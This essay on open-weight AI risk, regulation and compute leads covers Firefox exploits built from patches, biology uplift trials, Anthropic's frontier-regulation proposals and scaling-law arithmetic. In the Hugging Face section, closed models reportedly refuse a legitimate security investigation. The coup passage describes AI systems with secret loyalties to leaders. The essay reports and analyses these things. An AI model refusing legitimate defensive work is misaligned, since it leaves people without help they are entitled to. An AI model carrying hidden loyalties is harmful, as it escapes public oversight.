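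The dangerous capabilities of open-weight models have grown most clearly in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In a separate study that month, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. The browser's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

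That is a practical ability that many criminals could afford. The study doesn't show how much the open weights added, because skilled attackers have long studied published fixes and other models may be able to do the same. The clearest advantage of open weights for an attacker is that no company can refuse the request or notice it. The study also suggests shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, a defence that doesn't depend on who has the model.

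The biological evidence is harder to interpret, because models do much better on written tests than their users have done in the laboratory. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, asked practical questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access got 22% right in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 got 44%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks relevant to producing viruses, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%).

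The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and more than a doubling of a novice's chances. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. The trial is good evidence that those earlier models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But it can't rule out a small increase in a very large risk, and it provides little evidence about what an expert could do with a 2026 model.

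Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure the worst case for misuse. Tse and colleagues describe how researchers trained an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse, then compared it with open and closed alternatives. The trained model remained weaker than OpenAI's o3 and added at most slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models. This is close to the test that Kapoor and colleagues asked for, although OpenAI both ran the test and wanted to release the model.

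*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) acknowledged that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but argued that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. This argument is reasonable for harms that could kill thousands of people at once, but it can justify restricting almost anything unless a regulator also specifies what evidence would show that a model is safe enough.

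### The people who keep access

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is awkward for supporters of restriction. Closed models refused to help the company's staff investigate, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 did help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the closed models' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. By running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside its systems.

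Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that it had not yet released. The stronger model did harm even though the public had no access to it, and a model that anyone could download helped limit the damage.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security", as Fortune (2026) reports. Although its business is open models, Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". GLM-5.2 might have been just as useful to an attacker, so one successful defence doesn't show whether open weights help attackers or defenders more.

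A more fundamental objection is that some people always keep access to a restricted model, and they could use it to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that people seizing power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI could replace many of those people. A leader might staff a government or army with AI systems that obey only the leader, or the head of an AI project might build systems with secret loyalties. Senior people in a company or government might also gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in planning, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons development.

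No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument assumes AI well beyond today's. But the gap between insiders and the public may already be widening. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If a company uses such a model internally without releasing it, its staff have an ability that nobody else can match or examine. A rule that blocks public release would make this worse unless it also covered training and internal use.

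Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy critical AI systems from more than one supplier. They don't propose publishing the weights. Access can be restricted without being exclusive, for example if courts, opposition parties, universities and security companies can all use a model under supervision. Open-weight models can also reduce the advantage of insiders, but only to the extent that they keep up with the best internal models.

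### The regulatory capture dispute

Restricting the most capable models requires rules, and the companies that would have to follow those rules are helping to write them. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Some people suspect that leading AI developers want safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

In June, Anthropic (2026) asked for catastrophic-risk testing of the most capable models, the use of outside evaluators, and regular disclosure of results and incidents. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. The table draws on that essay and on Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*.

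| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed third parties test models, and the government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with the access of employees, as examiners do in banks |
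| Speed limit | Developers wait before they use a new model to build the next one |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that reach a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards |

VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. They quote Sacks, who called the plan "regulatory capture" and objected that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies with many small custom models could not.

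Whether Sacks is right depends on the compute threshold the law sets. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's reply that leading models now use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. With training compute growing fivefold a year, leading models would have passed 10²⁵ about three years ago.

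An H100 chip in a well-run training job performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes around 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $17 million at $2.50 an hour. If compliance cost another $20 million, a small company's costs for this run would more than double, while a developer that spends $2 billion on training would pay 1% more. If chips keep improving by 49% a year relative to their price, the same run will cost about $5 million in three years, and a fixed threshold will apply to ever smaller companies.

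Sacks has a strong case against the threshold in the October draft, but a weaker one against the principles. Amodei's July statement exempted less capable models from testing, and Parekh reports that the November essay favours thresholds based on ability over limits on compute. Most custom models need far less than 10²⁵ FLOP of additional training. A law could exempt the companies that adapt them by counting only the compute those companies add, unless the changes create a dangerous ability.

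Safety advocates attacked the October draft for the opposite reason. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, who would not have needed a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

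A company can gain from rules that burden its rivals or go easy on itself, and critics found signs of both in the draft. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. The November principles address more of the criticism. They would let the government license evaluators and stop a training run without proving an imminent danger, and Parekh notes that states could set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas. The waiting period would also hold back the leading companies most, since they have the most to gain from using their newest models to build better ones. That is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small rivals, although a leader could still benefit if the law made its closest competitors wait too.

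Even a good proposal may be a poor substitute for independent lawmaking. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that an unregulated race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026) argues in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that licensing doesn't have to lead to regulatory capture, since plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Legislators can use a company's technical knowledge without letting it choose the thresholds or the evaluators.

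*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes, so small developers with harmless products would face few extra costs. Liability works less well for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, or for an attack by an anonymous person using altered weights. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and Parekh notes that under this plan a company could follow the rules and still be sued.

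### Between open and closed

Developers have several options between publishing a model's weights at once and never publishing them.

| Scheme | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Approved testers get the model first, then users of a hosted service, then everyone gets the weights | Nobody can reverse the last stage |
| Delayed release | Everyone gets the weights after a waiting period | Another developer may publish a similar model sooner |
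| Capability tiers | Everyone gets weaker models, and approved users get the strongest | Somebody has to set the boundaries and keep them up to date |
| Open research with closed weights | Everyone gets the methods and safety findings | Users still depend on the owner's service |

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, approved security partners tested the model first, then Zhipu offered wider access through a hosted service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The early stages gave Zhipu time to find problems while it could still stop the release, but the Firefox study later showed that the model remained able to attack software. A staged release is a safeguard only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights.

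Delaying a model's release helps if defenders can use the time. With a few months' head start, they may be able to use the new model to find and repair many software flaws before attackers get it. A few months would do little against a biological threat if Amodei is right that a defence takes years. One developer's delay also achieves little when others don't follow it. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, because the industry has no common standard.

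Toh and Jain propose a standard with three capability tiers. Models for learning would have open weights and limited abilities. More capable models for research and business would require registration and monitoring as their abilities increased. Only approved organisations could use frontier models, and nobody outside the developer could download them. An independent body would assess each system's ability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and assign it the highest tier it reached on any of these.

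The top tier is hard to define as the frontier advances. If it always means "near the frontier", today's restricted models will become open within a year or two, even if their dangerous abilities have not changed. If it means a fixed level of ability, nearly every useful model may eventually end up in it. Tse and colleagues propose making the limit depend partly on society's defences. A model that was too dangerous before hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers improved their protections might be acceptable afterwards. That makes sense in principle, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure those defences, so for now regulators will have to set the limit largely by judgement.

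Open research with closed weights comes close to the partial openness that Bostrom recommended. A developer could publish its training methods, safety techniques and test results without giving attackers a finished model. This would help students and other developers. But training methods are most useful to rivals with enough chips to apply them, so publishing them could also intensify the race that worried Bostrom. Publishing safety techniques and test results carries less of that risk. Outsiders would still need access to the model to check the results, and a company that controls access can exclude its critics. Bank examiners don't need a bank's permission to inspect it, and a law based on Amodei's comparison could give AI evaluators the same right.

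## Whether a lead in computing power lasts

A developer's power over others lasts only while they can't get something as good elsewhere. The scaling law gives one reason to expect that they will soon be able to, since each tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that models trained or run on a small budget, which they call "meek" models, will approach the performance of the best ones even if the leading developers keep raising their spending exponentially.

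### How a growing budget can buy a shrinking lead

Suppose two developers each spend $1,000 on training, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends the same amount every year. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, in line with the past growth of large training runs. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year on the fixed budget and 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14 a year on the growing one.

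Putting both into the scaling law and subtracting gives the gap in loss. The floor L₀ is the same for both developers, so it cancels:

$$\text{gap}(t) = A\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left(3.92^{-\alpha t} - 14^{-\alpha t}\right) \approx 0.85\left(0.809^{t} - 0.664^{t}\right)$$

Each year the fixed budget removes 19% of its remaining loss above the floor, and the growing budget removes 34%. The bigger spender pulls away at first. Later it has almost nothing left to remove, while the other developer still does. The gap is widest when both losses are falling at the same absolute speed:

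$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln 3.57}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln 14}{\ln 3.92}\right) \approx 3.3\ \text{years}$$

The last column below converts the gap into the extra probability that the better model gives the true next token, on geometric average.

| Years | Growing budget | Loss above floor, fixed budget | Loss above floor, growing budget | Gap | Extra probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |
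| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 22% |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 9% |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 1.2% |

Spending 70 times as much gives a 22% advantage after 3.3 years, but by year ten the advantage is less than half that, even with spending 340,000 times as high. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty.

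They treat $1,000 as a frontier budget in 2017, so the ten-year row describes 2027. Its $340 million roughly matches the hundreds of millions of dollars that leading systems now cost. The twenty-year row can't happen, because its $110 trillion is about what the world economy produces in a year. But a limit on spending wouldn't help the leader. If the leader's spending stopped growing after five years, the gap after ten would be 0.064 instead of 0.088.

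The timing depends more on the exponent. With the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the same formula gives a peak at about nine years. The gap still closes, but that could then take decades.

Measured in years, the lead grows. After ten years, the fixed-budget developer has reached the loss that the other reached after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. After twenty years, it has reached the other's loss from year 10.4 and is 9.6 years behind, even though the gap in loss has shrunk to almost nothing. Whether that matters depends on what models can do when their loss is just above the floor.

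Real competitors rarely have fixed budgets. The developers of the leading open-weight models also spend more each year, and their measured lag is a matter of months. The calculation applies to a much poorer outsider, such as a university group with a fixed grant.

Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only want to run a model to catch up much faster. They assume that the effective size of the model a user can run for a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year, the slowest of the published estimates they considered. Under the usual training rule, a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute to train. The user's effective compute therefore grows about 227-fold a year (9² × 2.8), against 14-fold for the frontier, until the user can run the best available model. Catching up this way requires somebody to offer that model, and the estimate leaves out long chains of reasoning, which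 raise the cost of each answer.

Gundlach and colleagues compared these predictions with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. By 2025, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best at any price. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow. The data therefore support the prediction about running models more strongly than the one about training them.

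### What a small gap in loss can hide

An average over a whole text can hide a large difference on a few important tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, so the probability it gives the right answer rises from 10% to 100%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0023, a fifth of the twenty-year gap in the table. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also use elementary mathematics as an example.

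OpenAI's figures suggest that modest differences in loss can go with very large differences in ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This 0.15 difference is smaller than the widest gap in the calculation above, but OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Post-training also improved a great deal between the two models.

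Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's ability without changing its pre-training loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The main assumption behind the prediction of convergence is that every model is learning to predict the same fixed body of human text. There is only so much to learn from that text, so a slower learner eventually catches up. A model that practises on new problems, or learns from text written by other models, may have no such limit. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds for this kind of training, which is now a large part of how developers build frontier models.

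### Meek and mighty metrics

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a 2026 sequel led by Fogelson and Brown, the same MIT group asks which measures of performance eventually show two developers as equal. They treat a metric as a smooth function P(C) that gives performance for any amount of effective compute C and never falls as C increases.

Suppose one developer's effective compute grows by a factor *a* each year and a rival's by a larger factor *b*, both starting from C₀. A metric is "meek" if, for every such pair of growth rates and every starting point,

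$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^{t}C_0) - P(a^{t}C_0)\right] = 0$$

Otherwise it is "mighty". On a mighty metric the gap may settle at a constant or keep growing, but it does not vanish.

Their simplest theorem is that every metric with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both approach the same bound. The faster one gets close sooner but then has little room left to improve, so its lead shrinks.

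A metric without an upper bound can be meek too, but only if it grows extraordinarily slowly. As long as its growth is well behaved, it is meek when the ratio below shrinks to zero, and mighty when it does not:

$$\frac{P(C)}{\log\log C}\ \longrightarrow\ 0 \quad \text{as } C \text{ grows without limit}$$

The double logarithm marks the boundary because it turns exponential growth at different rates into a constant gap. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows in proportion to *t*, at the rate log *b* for one and log *a* for the other, so the ratio of the two logarithms approaches a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. The gap closes on any metric that grows more slowly than log log C, but in practice very few do. Raising compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP adds only 0.69 to log log C, so an unbounded metric on which anyone notices progress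 is almost certainly mighty.

| How performance grows with compute | Gap in the long run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | Shrinks to zero | Win rate against people, score on a fixed test |
| Like log log C | Settles at a constant | The boundary case |
| Like log C | Grows by a steady amount each year | Chess rating |
| Like a power of C | Grows ever faster | Length of task completed |

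Chess shows how one ability can appear in more than one row. In a simple model that ignores draws, a player's chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined strength. If the human world champion has a strength of 1, an ordinary chess program 1,000 and a better-funded one 100,000, the programs beat the champion 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. The ordinary program is enough to beat a human, and in practice a cheap smartphone can now defeat any grandmaster. But when the two programs play each other, the stronger one wins 99% of the games. Extra compute therefore keeps mattering only against an opponent that also improves.

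Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, have a maximum score of 100%, so a developer's lead on them shrinks as its competitors also approach that score. Yet going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate by a factor of ten. A student using a model for homework would hardly notice, but a bank using it for a million payments would have 1,000 mistakes to correct instead of 10,000. If the bank cares about each further tenfold reduction in errors, its measure of performance has no maximum, and the developer with more compute keeps pulling ahead on it.

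The length of task a model can complete follows from the same errors. If a task takes n steps, each with an independent error rate ε, and the model has to get all of them right with probability q, then

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, while one that errs on 0.1% has an even chance of completing 693. A difference of less than one percentage point in the error rate per step therefore makes a tenfold difference in the length of job a user can give the model. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

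METR measures this length as a time horizon, the human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues extend METR's earlier trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. They compare the frontier with a developer that starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and never raises its training budget. That developer moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. The constants they publish give these values:

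| Years after GPT-4 | Horizon, frontier | Horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 95.8% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 68 hours | 99.97% | 97.4% |

Between the two rows, the gap on one-hour tasks falls from 26 percentage points to under three, while the ratio of the horizons rises from 14 to 210. The gap would therefore narrow for someone who needs an hour's work done but widen for someone who wants to hand over a seven-year project. Fogelson and colleagues call these estimates stylised and don't offer them as forecasts.

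Some rewards depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, that model's developer gets the whole contract even if it leads by a hundredth of a point. The meek framework can't describe this case, because the reward depends on several developers' models at once. A shrinking gap in ability may not reduce such a reward at all. A smaller gap helps the runner-up only when luck also affects the result, since a developer that is slightly behind then has nearly an even chance of winning.

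The theorems concern the distant future, and even a meek metric can show a growing gap for years before the gap closes. They also assume that one developer's compute keeps growing faster than the other's. They do not determine which metric is right for a given use, because that depends on what people value. The framework is therefore less useful for prediction than for identifying what two people disagree about when one says the gap is closing and the other says it is growing.

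### How much of the frontier lead comes from compute

Compute would matter less if the leaders owed their position mainly to better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and methods. It used MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated each model's training compute from its size and amount of training data with the 6ND rule.

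Mertens and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. Here the result is the log-odds of a model's score y, ln(y/(1−y)), which has no ceiling. The factors are training compute, release period and developer. Release period accounts for progress that all developers share, and developer accounts for what one company does better than others with the same compute, which they call its "secret sauce". Whatever these factors don't explain is specific to the model.

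Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a score from 50% to 69%. To see what drove progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After correction for guessing, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
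|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Company-specific methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance differences to compute. Compute accounts for more than 100% of GPT-4.5's improvement, because the model did worse than its compute alone would predict. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without better access to compute.

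The study's least certain figure is GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI has never published it, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is probably too high, since Sacks put leading models at about 10²⁷ more than a year after GPT-4.5 came out. With 10²⁷ in the same regression, compute would still account for 2.4 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models that relied on such estimates, and compute remained the main driver. A more serious limitation is that they left out reasoning models, whose performance depends partly on inference compute. Adding the ten excluded models made frontier progress appear somewhat less dependent on scale.

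Below the frontier, methods matter much more. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold over the period, and company-specific and shared progress contributed about equally. When they included smaller developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. Microsoft, which mostly built small models, got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, some models were over 40 times more efficient than others.

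Some of this efficiency may come from larger models that someone else trained. Mertens and colleagues count the use of strong teacher models among a company's methods, and the 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so a small model can appear to need little compute even when it depends on a large one. With that reservation, the results fit the meek argument for existing abilities, which take less and less compute to reproduce. They also support the view that a developer needs a great deal of compute to reach new abilities first.

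### If the best methods stay private

The argument so far assumes that better algorithms reach everyone at once. In the calculation, the developer with the fixed budget gains 2.8-fold a year from research it may have had no part in. Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That looks fast enough to match the 2.8-fold rate, but in their estimates all of the gain came by the middle of the period, so an annual rate based on it would be unreliable.

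Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the published training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Training became 3.7 times more efficient with better recipes and 12 times more efficient with better data. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The largest runs in the study used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and some methods help only at larger scale, so the true rate could be higher for a well-equipped outsider, though a small developer couldn't use those methods.

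The table below repeats the earlier calculation, keeping the leader's algorithmic gain at 2.8 a year and lowering only the outsider's.

| Outsider's algorithmic gain per year | Widest gap in loss | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (everything shared) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1.9-fold (public methods only) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| None (better chips only) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

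Fogelson and colleagues are right that the gap on a meek metric closes in the long run as long as some progress is shared, even if that is only cheaper chips. But in the bottom row, the gap after twenty years is still wider than it ever gets when everything is shared, and in politics an advantage that lasts twenty years is a lasting one.

AI that speeds up research inside a laboratory could push outsiders towards the bottom of the table, depending mostly on whether the results reach them. Suppose AI agents double the pace of algorithmic research at one company, so that a 2.8-fold yearly gain becomes 2.8², or 7.8-fold. If its methods reach everyone after a year, the company stays 7.8 times ahead in effective compute, however long this continues. Outsiders also improve at the faster rate, after a delay, and reach any given loss sooner than they would have otherwise. If the methods never reach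 outsiders, who continue to improve 2.8-fold a year, the company's advantage multiplies by 2.8 every year.

Methods have often spread because researchers publish papers, change jobs or work out what a competitor must have done. Automating research could reduce the spread through job changes, because an AI agent can't leave to work for a competitor.

There is fair evidence that AI already speeds up this research. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before they had AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means individual researchers there have become more than twice as productive. METR (2026) also cites two surveys with self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold and twofold, but warns that both should be treated with great caution and that more code does not translate simply into more research.

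In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, draws on METR's November assessment of Anthropic. He thinks extra AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute for experiments. That rules out the strongest claims that compute would hold research back, though a shortage could still come later. If it does, a company will need plenty of chips as well as capable agents to speed up its research, and outsiders will gain less from a good open-weight model.

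OpenAI's loss record appeared in the same month and seemed to show the acceleration directly. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the values for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which means that the annual increase in the probability of the true token went from 2% to 17%. One would expect such a change if AI had begun to discover better training methods in secret, but several less dramatic explanations would also account for it.

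gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it already had. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing.

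The record may also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and a separate worry that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without adjusting the chart. Neither has been shown to explain the break, and a change made in 2024 would not easily explain a break in 2026.

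Progress on broader measures of ability did not speed up at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from December that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices stayed on trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Tests of ability do show an earlier acceleration, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links it to the arrival of reasoning models, well before agents could do much research.

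The blogger nostalgebraist applies that explanation to Anthropic as well. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger observes that the speed of progress roughly doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anyone who credits coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration has to explain why it looks so much like OpenAI's, which happened before such agents were any good. The simpler explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic about a year later.

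If that reading is correct, secrecy let OpenAI keep a major advance to itself for roughly a year before a rival with similar resources got the same benefit and caught up. That resembles the case in the thought experiment where methods spread after a delay, but it doesn't show that poorer outsiders also caught up.

The evidence that research has become faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that this has given anyone a lasting private lead. Loss curves can't settle whether anyone has such a lead without information about the compute and methods behind each model. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss curves gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and Kaplan has since published Anthropic's. Competitors can now use these curves to see how far behind they are on one measure, but the curves don't show them how to catch up.

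### Being good enough and being ahead

The consequences for power depend on what people want from a model. Some uses only require a model that reaches a certain standard, while in others the benefit comes from having a better model than somebody else.

| Use | What counts | What happens to the advantage of more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Translating, tutoring, summarising medical records | Reaching a high standard | It fades as cheaper models reach that standard |
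| Reproducing a known cyberattack or laboratory protocol | Crossing a threshold | It fades, and the danger spreads |
| Running a long project unattended | The length of task | It keeps growing |
| Attacking or defending a computer network | Being better than the opponent | It lasts while the lead lasts |
| Winning a contract reserved for the best model | Rank | It lasts even if the lead is tiny |

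In the first row, concentration at the frontier gives a developer little power over its users. A hospital that needs accurate summaries can leave its supplier as soon as a cheaper model is accurate enough, even if the supplier's newest model can also prove theorems. The supplier would keep its power over the hospital only if it also controlled something else the hospital needs, such as the software that stores its records.

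The second row is a problem for anyone who relies on restricted access. Once a model can help a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a better one adds less to the danger, and cheaper models will reach the same threshold in time. Restricting the frontier model delays widespread access to this ability. Gundlach and colleagues call the delay a "governance window", in which a few large developers can study the dangerous ability and prepare safeguards before it becomes common. They also warn that limits based on compute miss the small, efficient models that come later. Export controls can likewise delay a rival country's access to an ability with a fixed threshold, but they can't prevent it as long as that country's chips and algorithms keep improving.

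A contest is different because how capable a model needs to be depends on the opponent's model. If an attacker's model finds flaws that a defender's misses, the defender is vulnerable, even if last year's best model would have missed them too. The same goes for armies and for companies that trade against each other in financial markets. Amodei's fear that an authoritarian government might gain military superiority concerns this kind of contest, in which controls on chips could have a lasting effect. How large an advantage a given lead brings is still uncertain, since attack and defence may draw on different abilities.

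More chips also let their owner run more copies of a model. If two organisations have equally good models but one can run 100,000 agents and the other 1,000, the first can examine 100 times as much software or test 100 times as many research ideas. The amount of such work has no ceiling, and giving everyone the same weights does not equalise it. Even if all models became equally good, ownership of data centres would still matter for any job that can be split among many agents. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much more money an actor would earn by using extra inference compute in this way, and expect the answer to vary between industries.

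Customers' choices also affect whether the gap in compute keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues single out revenue as an especially important measure, because developers can keep multiplying their spending only if their income grows too. If most buyers decide that a cheaper model is good enough, the leaders will have to slow the growth of their spending, and outsiders will find it easier to catch up. The rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue up to August 2026 suggests that many buyers were still willing to pay for the best models.

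## How closely open models follow closed ones, and what that depends on

DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 model in April 2026, and estimates of its lag behind closed models differ almost fourfold. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model only 2.2 months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests, but the estimates also depend on what counts as a match and which date marks the end of the lag.

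### How to count a month of lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count back from the day a model's weights become public to the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on that day |
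|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

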